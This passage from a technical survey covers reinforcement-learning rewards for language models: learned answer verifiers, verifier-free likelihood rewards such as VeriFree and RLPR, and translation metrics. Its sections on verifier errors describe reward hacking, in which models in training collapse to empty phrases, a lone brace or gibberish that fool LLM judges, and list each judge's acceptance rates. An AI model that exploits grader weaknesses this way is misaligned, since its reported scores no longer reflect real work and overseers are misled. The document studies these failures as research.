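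Training only on generated plots also lowered accuracy on ordinary ViRL39K questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. Training on a mixture of one third plots and two thirds ordinary questions avoided this loss and still raised accuracy on the 20-point plots by 27.5 percentage points, compared with 33.0 for plots alone. Training only on ordinary questions did not improve accuracy on those plots.

Counting may be another task where answers alone are enough. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, PAPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a counting benchmark from 73.9% with GRPO to 89.8%. But DAPO, which has no perception term, reached 90.1%, even in the run that later collapsed.

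### What a higher score establishes

To attribute a higher score on a visual benchmark to better perception, researchers need a matched run without training images and a test in which changing the image changes the answer. The 3-billion-parameter model trained on Geometry3K shows why both matter. It improved by 24 points, but its ability to find a named point changed little.

A model that can solve a problem as text may fail to read it from an image. When Xiang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, it solved 67.4% of their physics problems when they were presented as text and 53.0% when they were presented as images. Of the problems it solved as text, it solved only 64.8% as images. A group of Chinese high-school students, tested on a smaller sample, did about equally well on both versions.

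Most of this evidence comes from instruction-tuned Qwen models, so it has little direct bearing on strict zero-RL, which starts from a base model. A base model may gain even more from training without images, because it can learn to give usable answers from text alone. Training VisualThinker-R1-Zero's starting model without images would be a good test of this, because that model often wrote HTML instead of answering.

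## Learned verifiers for short answers across subjects

Programs can check the answers to mathematics problems, logic puzzles and many questions about images. Physics, law, biology and finance also have questions with short, definite answers, but a correct answer in these subjects can be written in many more ways. Exact match rejected some correct answers even in the search experiments, where most answers were names or other simple facts. To train on a wider range of subjects, several groups replaced the checking program with a small language model that judges whether an answer means the same as the reference answer.

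### Why string rules fail

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, give an example from chemistry. A solution contains two alcohols, ethanol and 1-propanol, and the task is to find the partial pressure of each in the vapour. The reference answer is "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr". These answers are just as correct:

| Answer | Differs from the reference in |
|---|---|
| Ethanol contributes 30.0 torr and 1-propanol 26.32 torr | Wording |
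| 4.00 kPa, 3.51 kPa | Units |
| 1-propanol 26.3 torr, ethanol 30.0 torr | Order |

A standard rule-based verifier rejected an answer similar to the full sentence. A programmer could write a rule for each case, but a rule that ignores labels and order would also accept the wrong answer of 26.3 torr for ethanol and 30.0 torr for 1-propanol. Every subject adds its own difficulties. In biology, "adrenaline" and "epinephrine" are the same hormone. In contract law, "void" and "voidable" look alike but mean different things. An interest rate of 5% might appear as 0.05 or 500 basis points.

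Whether 1 + 3.14 counts as equivalent to 1 + π may depend on the question and the marking criteria, as *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) notes. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that only 60.3% of the real mathematics exam questions it examined had a single numerical answer that rules could check. Across many subjects, the share was 45.4%.

A learned verifier reads the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and outputs yes or no. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the question is a differential equation, the reference answer is 1/y = −x² + Cx, and the model's answer is y = 1/(Cx − x²). The verifier takes the reciprocal of both sides and accepts the answer. A small model may be good enough for this because it doesn't have to solve the equation. The task is also much narrower than that of a reward model for open-ended text, which has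 no reference answer to compare with.

### Building General-Reasoner

Ma and colleagues posted their work in May 2025 and published it at that year's NeurIPS conference. They needed questions from many subjects with reliable short answers, and collected them in four steps:

1. They started from WebInstruct, a set of about 5 million questions and instructions from sites such as Stack Exchange and educational portals. They went back to the original web pages and dropped questions without a clear human-written answer.
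2. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro picked out the questions with short answers that a verifier could check, about 1 million in all.
3. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each question's subject, difficulty and type of answer. The team then removed mathematics below university level so that mathematics would not dominate.
4. Gemini 2.0 Flash tried each question eight times, and the team removed those it always or never answered correctly.

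This left about 230,000 questions, which the team released as WebInstruct-verified. The last step probably removed many questions with wrong reference answers, since Gemini would rarely make the same mistake. But it also removed valid questions that were too hard for Gemini, and it based the difficulty on Gemini's ability instead of that of the much smaller models that would train on the questions.

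Using Gemini to check answers during training too would have been very expensive, so the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on Gemini's attempted answers and its verdicts on them. The resulting model, General-Verifier, writes a short comparison before giving its verdict.

Ma and colleagues tested General-Verifier on 50,000 answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. It accepted 78.7% of them, while a rule-based verifier accepted 22.2%. The rule-based verifier did worst on lists and free text. The gap was wide in physics and engineering but narrower in economics, where more of the questions are multiple choice. The test includes only answers that Gemini had accepted, so it doesn't measure how often either verifier accepts a wrong answer, and a verifier that accepted everything would score 100%.

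### What General-Reasoner learned

The team ran strict zero-RL on four base models, using GRPO with groups of 8. A response with no recognisable final answer scored −0.5. An answer that General-Verifier accepted scored 1, minus 0.05 for each unit of difference in length from the reference answer, with the deduction capped at 0.5. A correct answer written as a full sentence could therefore score half as much as a terse one, even though the verifier accepted both.

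The table gives accuracy in per cent. MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are broad tests of academic subjects, and TheoremQA requires applying theorems from mathematics, physics, engineering and finance.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | SuperGPQA | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 47.7 | 29.3 | 26.7 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0 | 33.8 | 30.7 | 36.6 |
| General-Reasoner from 7B base | 58.9 | 38.8 | 34.2 | 45.3 |
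| Qwen2.5-14B base | 53.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 62.7 | 41.4 | 35.8 | 41.9 |
| General-Reasoner from 14B base | 66.6 | 43.4 | 39.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-4B base | 51.6 | 26.3 | 25.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, without thinking mode | 61.8 | 41.7 | 32.1 | 42.0 |
| General-Reasoner from Qwen3-4B base | 62.8 | 42.9 | 32.5 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-14B base | 64.2 | 45.9 | 36.5 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct, without thinking mode | 70.9 | 54.8 | 39.8 | 42.4 |
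| General-Reasoner from Qwen3-14B base | 70.3 | 56.1 | 39.9 | 54.4 |

General-Reasoner beat the instruction-tuned version of the same model in 15 of the 16 comparisons, though some margins are tiny. The GPQA Diamond scores are the least reliable, because the test has only 198 questions. The paper reports 38.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model in its main results, 5 points above the instruction-tuned model, but 34.3% in a later comparison, only half a point above it.

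The improvement was also less general than the averages suggest. On MMLU-Pro, the 7-billion-parameter model beat its instruction-tuned counterpart by 5.0 points in engineering, 4.8 in chemistry and 4.1 in mathematics. It led by only 0.8 points in law and trailed by 0.6 in philosophy and 1.3 in history. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which another group trained on mathematics from the same base model, scored 59.4% on MMLU-Pro, slightly above General-Reasoner's 58.9%, though it was 8 points behind on TheoremQA.

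When Ma and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model only on the mathematics questions in their dataset, it scored 2.0 points lower on MMLU-Pro and 4.4 points lower on SuperGPQA than when they used the full dataset. The wider range of questions therefore helped, but training on mathematics alone produced most of the gain on MMLU-Pro.

To measure the verifier's contribution, they trained the Qwen3-4B base model for 120 steps with General-Verifier and again with rules. The learned verifier raised MMLU-Pro from 58.1% to 60.1%, GPQA Diamond from 37.9% to 39.4%, and SuperGPQA and mathematics by 0.4 points each. These gains are small for a verifier that accepts more than three times as many correct answers as the rules do. But the run with rules stopped improving on MMLU-Pro at about step 60, so a longer comparison might have shown a larger difference.

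### A verifier that gives only a verdict

Su and colleagues, at Tencent and Soochow University, had published a similar method two months earlier. They used 773,000 Chinese school mathematics questions and 638,000 college exam questions from at least 48 subjects. The exam questions were multiple choice, but the team removed the wrong options so that the model had to write its own answer.

The team trained their verifier, RM-7B, on verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with the larger model as judge, saved 160,000 responses and verdicts, and then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. Because the 7-billion-parameter model was changing as it trained, its responses included some of the odd formatting that a verifier has to handle in practice. RM-7B gives its verdict without first writing any reasoning.

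The probability of that verdict can also serve as a soft reward. If RM-7B gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the response earns 0.7 instead of 1. In multi-subject training from the Qwen2.5-7B base model, soft rewards raised accuracy from 27.3% to 31.2% with one algorithm but made almost no difference with another (29.1% and 29.0%).

The contrast with rules grew as the team added training questions. Both verifiers gave rewards of 0 or 1 in this experiment.

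| Training questions | Mathematics, rules | Mathematics, RM-7B | Multi-subject, rules | Multi-subject, RM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 60,000 | 63.1% | 63.6% | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 | 51.7% | 65.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% |

On WebInstruct, the source of General-Reasoner's questions, training with RM-7B led to 44.0% accuracy, compared with 33.9% for training with rules. This gap is much wider than the one Ma and colleagues found, but Su and colleagues used a cruder rule that checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response, even though the mathematics references averaged 34 to 54 words. The larger model used to train RM-7B also graded the final tests, so the trained models may have benefited from learning what that grader accepts.

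### How errors change the reward

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p. The verifier accepts right answers at a rate a and wrong ones at a rate b. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews research on verifier errors, calls b the false-positive rate and 1 − a the false-negative rate. Right answers contribute pa to the expected reward and wrong ones contribute (1 − p)b, so

expected reward = pa + (1 − p)b = b + (a − b)p

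As long as a is greater than b, a more accurate model receives a higher expected reward. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.05, raising accuracy by 10 percentage points raises the expected reward by 0.085, compared with 0.1 under a perfect verifier. Random verifier errors therefore slow learning without changing its direction.

False negatives mainly waste rollouts. If a model answers correctly 30% of the time, a verifier that accepts 78.7% of right answers and no wrong ones would give at least one reward in 88% of groups of 8. The same calculation gives 42% for a verifier that accepts 22.2% of right answers, so General-Reasoner could still learn from rules that missed most correct answers. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a rule that rejects one correct list will probably reject others like it.

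False positives are more dangerous because b is an average over the wrong answers that the model currently writes. It says little about a rare wrong answer that nearly always works. With a = 0.9, b = 0.05 and p = 0.3, the expected reward for honest work is

0.05 + 0.85 × 0.3 = 0.305

If the verifier accepts some meaningless phrase 60% of the time, a model that writes only that phrase gets an average reward of 0.6, almost twice what it gets by trying to answer the questions, but its accuracy falls to zero. Trying to answer gives a higher reward only if accuracy exceeds (0.6 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 65%.

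### Empty phrases that earn rewards

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, report a training run that used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the verifier. The responses of the model being trained shrank to phrases of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the verifier kept accepting them.

They then tested ten such phrases and symbols, including a colon and a single space, as complete responses to questions from five datasets. The table gives the percentage of these responses that each verifier accepted, both averaged over all phrases and datasets and for the combination of phrase and dataset it accepted most often.

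| Verifier | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| RM-7B | 1.1 | 11.5 |

General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer for 87.0% of AIME problems and a blank space for 66.8% of MATH problems. In General-Reasoner's training, a response containing only such a phrase would earn a reward of −0.5 because it has no marked final answer. A model could still mark the phrase as its final answer, though Ma and colleagues report no collapse into such responses.

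A verifier can have this weakness even when its verdicts closely match human ones. On 500 ordinary responses, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed with human verdicts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But ordinary models rarely answer a question with just a colon, so such a test won't reveal that a verifier accepts one as correct.

Zhao and colleagues addressed the problem by adding examples of it to the verifier's training data. They had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled it as a wrong answer. They added these examples to the 160,000 from Su and colleagues and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined set. The resulting verifier, Master-RM-7B, accepted the ten phrases 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case, although none of them appeared among the added examples.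 Its agreement with people was still 0.90. These results cover only a fixed list of phrases, and a model in training can discover others.

Asking the verifier to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts did not reliably reduce false positives. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the false-positive rate fell from 51.4% to 5.3% on one multi-subject dataset but rose from 87.6% to 95.5% on school mathematics. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the overall average false-positive rate rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

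Removing the question from the verifier's prompt reduced false positives more in mathematics than on a more general dataset. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's false positive rate on school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero, perhaps because the verifier had been solving the problem itself and comparing its own solution with the reference. On NaturalReasoning, the more general dataset, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. A verifier also needs the question when it determines whether two answers are equivalent, as with 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π.

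### Training with rules and models together

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared rules and learned verifiers in zero-RL runs. They first asked GPT-4o to label correct and incorrect answers, and human checkers agreed closely with its labels. On four mathematics datasets, more than 98% of the answers that rules accepted were correct. One widely used program, Math-Verify, recognised about 95% of correct answers on three of the datasets and 88% on the fourth. On General-Reasoner's questions, it recognised only 47%. (Ma and colleagues' figure of 22.2% came from different answers, with Gemini as the standard.)

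The team then combined the two methods. Responses that the rules accepted earned the reward, and a learned verifier checked only the rest. This recovers some of the rules' false negatives but can't remove their false positives, because the verifier can only add to the accepted answers.

All runs below started from the Qwen2.5-7B base model. The two mathematics columns give average accuracy on six benchmarks after training on DeepScaleR and Skywork-OR1, two sets of mathematics problems. The last column gives accuracy on GPQA Diamond after training on General-Reasoner's questions. Each score is from the best checkpoint.

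| Verifier | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | General-Reasoner's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules, then General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules, then DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules, then the same model fine-tuned as a verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

General-Verifier improved all three results, which is independent support for Ma and colleagues' method. Its 3.6-point gain on GPQA Diamond amounts to about seven questions.

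The last row shows a failure that did not show up in accuracy tests. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on correct verdicts made it better at verifying fixed answers, and it recognised 62% of the correct answers that rules missed, up from 49%. But after about 450 steps of training on DeepScaleR, the verifier's reward jumped while the reward according to GPT-4o fell. The model being trained had learned to answer with a single "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. On General-Reasoner's questions, the two rewards diverged after about 200 steps, and the best score was slightly below that of the untrained base model.

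Huang and colleagues also attacked the verifiers with 13 kinds of fake answer. General-Verifier accepted 22.1% of answers that began with a false assurance of correctness and 18.1% of gibberish answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted only 0.4% of empty symbols, a very different result from Zhao and colleagues' test. Much of this difference is probably due to the prompts, because Huang and colleagues left the question out for verifiers without special training and told them to reject nonsense.

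xVerify was the most robust verifier. Like RM-7B, it gives a verdict without reasoning first. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted at most 1.1% of the fake answers in each of six main categories. When the team used it in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that a fake answer can mislead a verifier's written reasoning, so a verifier that writes none is harder to exploit. RM-7B's low error rates in Zhao and colleagues' tests fit this explanation. But General-Verifier writes out its reasoning and held up in training even though it failed many of the attacks, so a weakness does harm only if the model being trained starts producing answers that exploit it.

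### Newer verifiers and better tests

Learned verifiers appear to be most useful when answers have complicated forms. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares Math-Verify with 13 learned verifiers on 168 difficult cases and also trains models with both kinds of verifier. It finds that a strong learned verifier matters most when the training answers are hard to check.

*AutoVerifier* is designed to make such a verifier easier to correct. It records recurring mistakes as short rules and adds them to the verifier's code or prompt only if a test on earlier cases finds no new errors. *AutoVerifier* reports beating previous verifiers by a large margin on four benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues' results show that benchmark accuracy alone does not make a verifier safe for training.

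Other researchers have improved how verifiers are tested. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrites reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning, so any rejection is a false negative and no stronger model is needed to judge it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model with deliberately flawed verifiers, including a language model, while an exact checker scores every rollout to show how far the reward has drifted from the exact score at each step. Its task also requires the model to cite reasons for its answer. One exploit was to pad the answer, which an overall F1 score did not show.

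### Supervision through the verifier

"Zero" accurately describes the training of a model trained this way, which uses no example solutions, but not the whole system, because the model still learns from a stronger one. General-Reasoner used Gemini to choose its questions, set their difficulty and judge which answers were equivalent, and it trained the verifier on those judgements. At 768 questions per step and 8 rollouts per question, 700 steps produce about 4.3 million rollouts, most of them graded by this verifier.

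Each verdict indicates only whether the final answer was right, so this supervision provides much less information than a written solution would. It also need not limit the trained model to the judge's ability, because comparing an answer with a reference is easier than finding the answer. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 31.2% on multi-subject questions, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the teacher model for its verifier, scored 22.6%. However, the smaller model had trained on questions from the same collection, so some of its lead may come from familiarity with the exam's answers. General-Reasoner's question filter sets a more definite limit, because it removed every question that Gemini 2.0 Flash failed in all eight attempts. VeriFree and RLPR avoid a separate verifier by using the probability that the model itself assigns to the reference answer.

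## Scoring against a reference answer without a verifier

VeriFree and RLPR, both from mid-2025, are based on the idea that good reasoning should make the reference answer more likely. They remove the verifier but still need a reliable reference answer.

### How VeriFree works

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, derive VeriFree from the ordinary reward of 0 or 1. Let x be the question, z the model's reasoning, y the answer it writes next, and y\* the reference answer. In ordinary training, the model samples both z and y, and earns 1 if y is correct. Suppose that only the exact string y\* counts as correct. Given the reasoning z, the chance of earning the reward is then P(y\* | x, z), the probability that the model writes y\* next. Averaging over the reasoning gives

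expected reward = average over z of P(y\* | x, z)

The trainer can therefore pass the reference answer through the model once and read its probability, instead of sampling an answer and marking it. That single pass takes little computation compared with generating the reasoning.

Changing the model's parameters can raise this average in two ways, so the gradient has two parts:

P(y\* | x, z) × [∇ log P(z | x) + ∇ log P(y\* | x, z)]

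The first part makes the reasoning more likely, in proportion to the reward it received. The second makes the reference answer more likely after that reasoning, like supervised fine-tuning on the answer with more weight when the reasoning is good. VeriFree thus includes some supervised learning, but only on short answers, not worked solutions.

Suppose the model writes two pieces of reasoning for one question. After the first, the reference answer has a probability of 0.8, and after the second, 0.1. VeriFree subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts, as RLOO does, so the first gets an advantage of +0.7 and the second −0.7. The answer parts keep the weights 0.8 and 0.1. If the model sampled its answers instead and a checker marked them, the advantages would depend on luck:

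| First answer | Second answer | Chance | Advantage of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 72% | +1 |
| Right | Right | 8% | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18% | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 2% | −1 |

The average difference in reward is again +0.7, but 26% of the time the two rollouts get the same reward and the model learns nothing about which reasoning was better. In another 2%, the update favours the worse reasoning. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in general, the variance of the gradient with sampled answers equals VeriFree's variance plus a non-negative term for the randomness of the answer. The proof assumes exact matching, so it doesn't cover a verifier that accepts equivalent answers.

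Some earlier methods also scored the reference answer, but they used the logarithm of its probability and gave the answer part a fixed weight of 1. Suppose flawed reasoning ends with a total of 7 apples when the right answer is 6. A fixed weight would still train the model to write 6, which teaches it to ignore its own reasoning, whereas VeriFree's weight would be close to 0.

### One wording among several

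The assumption that only one string is correct often fails. Suppose after some reasoning the model gives the reference wording a probability of 0.3 and an equally correct wording a probability of 0.6. It would answer correctly 90% of the time, but its reward would be 0.3. One training question asks which type of object's distance astronomers determine using the period-luminosity relation. The trained model answered "Cepheid variables", while the reference answer is "cepheid variable stars".

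Splitting probability between correct wordings does little harm if every rollout for a question splits it in the same proportions, because the rewards all shrink by the same factor and keep their order. The order can change when the reasoning also affects the wording. For example, reasoning that gives the reference wording a probability of 0.5 and the other correct wording 0.1 leads to a right answer only 60% of the time, but it gets a higher reward than reasoning that leads to a right answer 90% of the time and gives the reference wording less than 0.5.

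Zhou and colleagues tested how much this matters on a set of mathematics problems. They used a larger trained model to collect equivalent correct answers, then trained the Qwen3-1.7B base model with and without them. Including them improved accuracy only slightly. Omitting them may matter more outside mathematics, where wording varies more.

### VeriFree's results

The team ran strict zero-RL on Qwen3 base models of three sizes. They took General-Reasoner's questions, kept those with answers shorter than seven tokens, and used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to remove noisy ones, which left about 61,000. For comparison, they trained the same models with General-Verifier. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

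| Model | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B base | 33.3 | 17.4 | 17.7 |
| The same, with General-Verifier | 47.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| The same, with VeriFree | 46.9 | 24.8 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-4B base | 47.2 | 24.7 | 24.7 |
| The same, with General-Verifier | 63.0 | 34.3 | 44.4 |
| The same, with VeriFree | 63.5 | 35.1 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3-8B base | 59.8 | 31.0 | 38.9 |
| The same, with General-Verifier | 65.9 | 37.1 | 43.9 |
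| The same, with VeriFree | 67.2 | 38.0 | 44.4 |

VeriFree roughly matches the verifier here, leading slightly with the largest model and trailing clearly on GPQA with the smallest. All three benchmarks are multiple choice, so they don't test whether training on a single wording hurts free-form answers. The mathematics results are more mixed. With the 8-billion-parameter model, VeriFree scored 25.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 17.8% for the verifier. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, it scored 30.5%, below both the verifier (39.0%) and the untrained base model (38.2%). Part of that drop may have occurred because Math-Verify, which marked the answers, rejected correct ones.

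During training, the average probability of the reference answer rose with accuracy on MMLU-Pro, with a correlation of 0.82. This correlation is weak evidence for Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the probability is a good proxy for reasoning ability, because almost any two quantities that improve during training will correlate.

Two details of the method mattered in tests on the smallest model. Final accuracy on MMLU-Pro was more than 3% lower when the other rollouts' rewards were not subtracted. The spot where the reasoning ends and the reference answer begins also needed care, because a tokeniser may merge the bracket that closes the answer tag with whatever follows it. Swapping in a different answer can then change the tokens at the join, and the model would learn from a sequence it would not have produced itself. Ending the reasoning just before the bracket avoided this, while a version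 that split the text after the whole tag was unstable.

### RLPR: averaging over tokens

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so one unlikely token can make the score very low. In *RLPR*, which followed VeriFree by a month, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) give the example of a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large (0.0063 to 0.0315) but barely changes the average (0.54 to 0.55). RLPR therefore uses the average.

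The average has its own weakness, because the model predicts each token of the reference answer with the earlier ones in its context. Suppose the model wrongly concludes that a company is based in San Diego, and the reference answer is "San Francisco, California". If each word and the comma is one token, the probabilities might be 0.95, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99. The product is 0.02, but the average is 0.74, since three of the four tokens are easy to predict whatever the reasoning was. Correct reasoning might raise the second probability to 0.95 and the average to 0.97, so it would still score higher, but by a narrower margin than with the product.

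RLPR partly corrects for such easy tokens by calculating the same average without any reasoning and subtracting it:

reward = average with reasoning − average without reasoning, limited to between 0 and 1

If the average without reasoning is 0.6, the wrong reasoning above gets a reward of 0.14 and the correct reasoning gets 0.37. Subtracting this average would not by itself change GRPO's advantages, because the average is the same for every rollout of a question and GRPO already compares each reward with the group's mean. The lower limit does change them, because all reasoning that makes the reference answer less likely than it is without reasoning gets the same reward of 0.

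RLPR's third component drops questions whose rewards have a standard deviation below a threshold. Without this filter, if eight rollouts all earned between 0.90 and 0.91, GRPO would divide by a tiny standard deviation and turn trivial differences into large advantages. The threshold follows a moving average because the typical spread changes during training.

Yu and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on about 78,000 non-mathematics questions from General-Reasoner. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column averages these three benchmarks and four others.

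| Training | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | TheoremQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3 | 32.4 | 41.4 | 40.9 |
| Rule-based verifier | 55.1 | 36.2 | 52.2 | 52.6 |
| General-Reasoner | 55.4 | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.0 |
| VeriFree | 53.8 | 36.7 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| RLPR | 56.0 | 37.6 | 55.4 | 53.6 |

RLPR's 0.6-point lead over General-Reasoner on MMLU-Pro is negligible, because the team tested only 1,000 questions and the gap amounts to six of them. Its 3.3-point lead on TheoremQA is more substantial. But General-Reasoner was trained on different data, so the rule-based run is a better comparison, and RLPR beat that run by only 1.0 point on average. The VeriFree scores come from Yu and colleagues' own run, because the VeriFree team had released only Qwen3 models. VeriFree was also sensitive to the prompt. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, one of three templates lowered its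 score by 8 points, while RLPR's results hardly changed.

RLPR also outperformed rule-based rewards on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (42.3% against 38.5%) and slightly on an instruction-tuned Gemma model (26.0% against 25.3%). The method can therefore work outside the Qwen family, although these runs are not zero-RL.

To find out what each component contributed, the team removed them one at a time:

| Version | TheoremQA | Minerva |
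|---|---|---|
| Full RLPR | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| Without subtracting the no-reasoning score | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| Without removing low-variation questions | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| With the whole answer's probability in place of the average | 33.5 | 34.2 |

The last version scored below the untrained model on both tests. VeriFree uses the whole answer's probability successfully, but only after discarding answers of seven tokens or more. RLPR has no such limit, so it can use more of the data.

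The team also checked the rewards directly by having people mark eight responses to each of 50 general and 50 mathematics questions. It then calculated how often each scoring method ranked a right response above a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On the general questions, rules scored 0.61 and General-Verifier 0.69. The probability reward did at least 20% better than General-Verifier, even when it came from a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. Yet the models trained with these two rewards differ by only a point or two, so better scoring of individual responses apparently brings a much smaller improvement in what the model learns.

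### What happens as answers get longer

The probability of a long answer is close to zero however good the reasoning is. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Better reasoning that raises each token's probability to 0.51 makes the answer 52 times as likely, but the difference in reward is still far too small to affect training. Taking the natural logarithm turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum and gives scores of about −138.6 and −134.7, which are easy to tell apart.

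*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on short and long answers. Its runs started from the instruction-tuned models Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so they are not zero-RL. On short mathematics answers, all the rewards worked about equally well when the model always chose its most likely next token. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen scored 55.9% after training with rewards of 0 or 1, 56.5% with the answer's probability as the reward, 57.4% with the average token probability, and 56.8% with the log-probability.

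When the model sampled its answers at random instead, the log-probability version fell to 44.2% and the average version to 47.3%, while the other two stayed above 53%. A log-probability reward heavily penalizes a model for assigning the right answer a probability near zero, so the model learns to spread its probability over several plausible answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think this explains why log-probability rewards did worse in an earlier test on MATH.

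For long answers, they used mathematical proofs and general instructions with written responses. They measured success by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the reference text better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. These are the results for Qwen on proofs:

| Reward | Perplexity | Average length of reasoning, in tokens |
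|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.27 | 226 |
| Probability of the whole answer, as in VeriFree | 3.27 | 225 |
| Average token probability, as in RLPR | 2.78 | 10 |
| Log-probability | 2.77 | 5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, without reasoning | 2.77 | 5 |

The model learned nothing from VeriFree's reward, as expected from the arithmetic. The other two rewards did as well as supervised fine-tuning, but only because the model stopped reasoning. The lengths include the tags, so a length of five tokens means the reasoning section is empty. Before training, longer reasoning tended to make the reference answer less likely, so the rewards favored shorter reasoning. In the mathematics experiments, reasoning also shortened at first under log-probability rewards, but it later recovered, which never happened on proofs. Penalizing short reasoning or drift from the starting model preserved the reasoning but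 made the model worse at predicting the answers.

These results don't rule out learning to reason from long reference answers. JEPO, an earlier method with a related reward, eventually beat supervised fine-tuning after training for about ten times as long. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested RLPR's average without subtracting the no-reasoning score, so it is unknown how the full method would do. Perplexity also measures only how well a model predicts one particular proof, so a model that wrote a different valid proof might score badly.

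Later methods mostly keep the logarithm. *GeneralThinker* (2026) rewards reasoning by the log-probability of the reference answer, because a verifier's 0 or 1 gives little information. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also describes log-probabilities as more practical for long references. It covers NOVER, which uses perplexity only to rank the rollouts in a group, and other methods that score only the tokens that reveal most about the reasoning.

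### Translation: comparing the text itself

A trainer can also let the model write its own answer and measure how close that answer is to the reference. Translation suits this approach because a sentence has many good translations and researchers have spent decades developing automatic metrics to score them. *MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used two such metrics as rewards. BLEU counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. COMETKiwi, a model trained on human quality ratings, scores a translation against the source sentence and needs no reference.

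They trained the Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B base models with GRPO on 13,130 examples of translation between English and Chinese. A response in the wrong format scored −3, and one in the right format scored 1 plus its score on the metric. The table gives results for English to Chinese. The team used a third metric, XCOMET, only for testing.

| Model | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
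| BLEU as reward | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| COMETKiwi as reward | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| Sum of both as reward | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4o | 41.1 | 69.0 | 75.4 |

Each reward mainly raised its own metric. Training on COMETKiwi lowered BLEU by 8 points. In Chinese-to-English translation, training on BLEU lowered both other metrics below the untrained model's scores. BLEU favoured literal translations, while COMETKiwi favoured ones that kept the meaning but departed from the reference wording. Using the sum of the two rewards avoided both extremes.

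The 7-billion-parameter model trained on both rewards scores about as well as GPT-4o on these metrics. But it was trained to maximize two of the three, and the third, XCOMET, was trained on human ratings of translations, like COMETKiwi, so it may share some of COMETKiwi's biases. Blind ratings by human translators would be better evidence.

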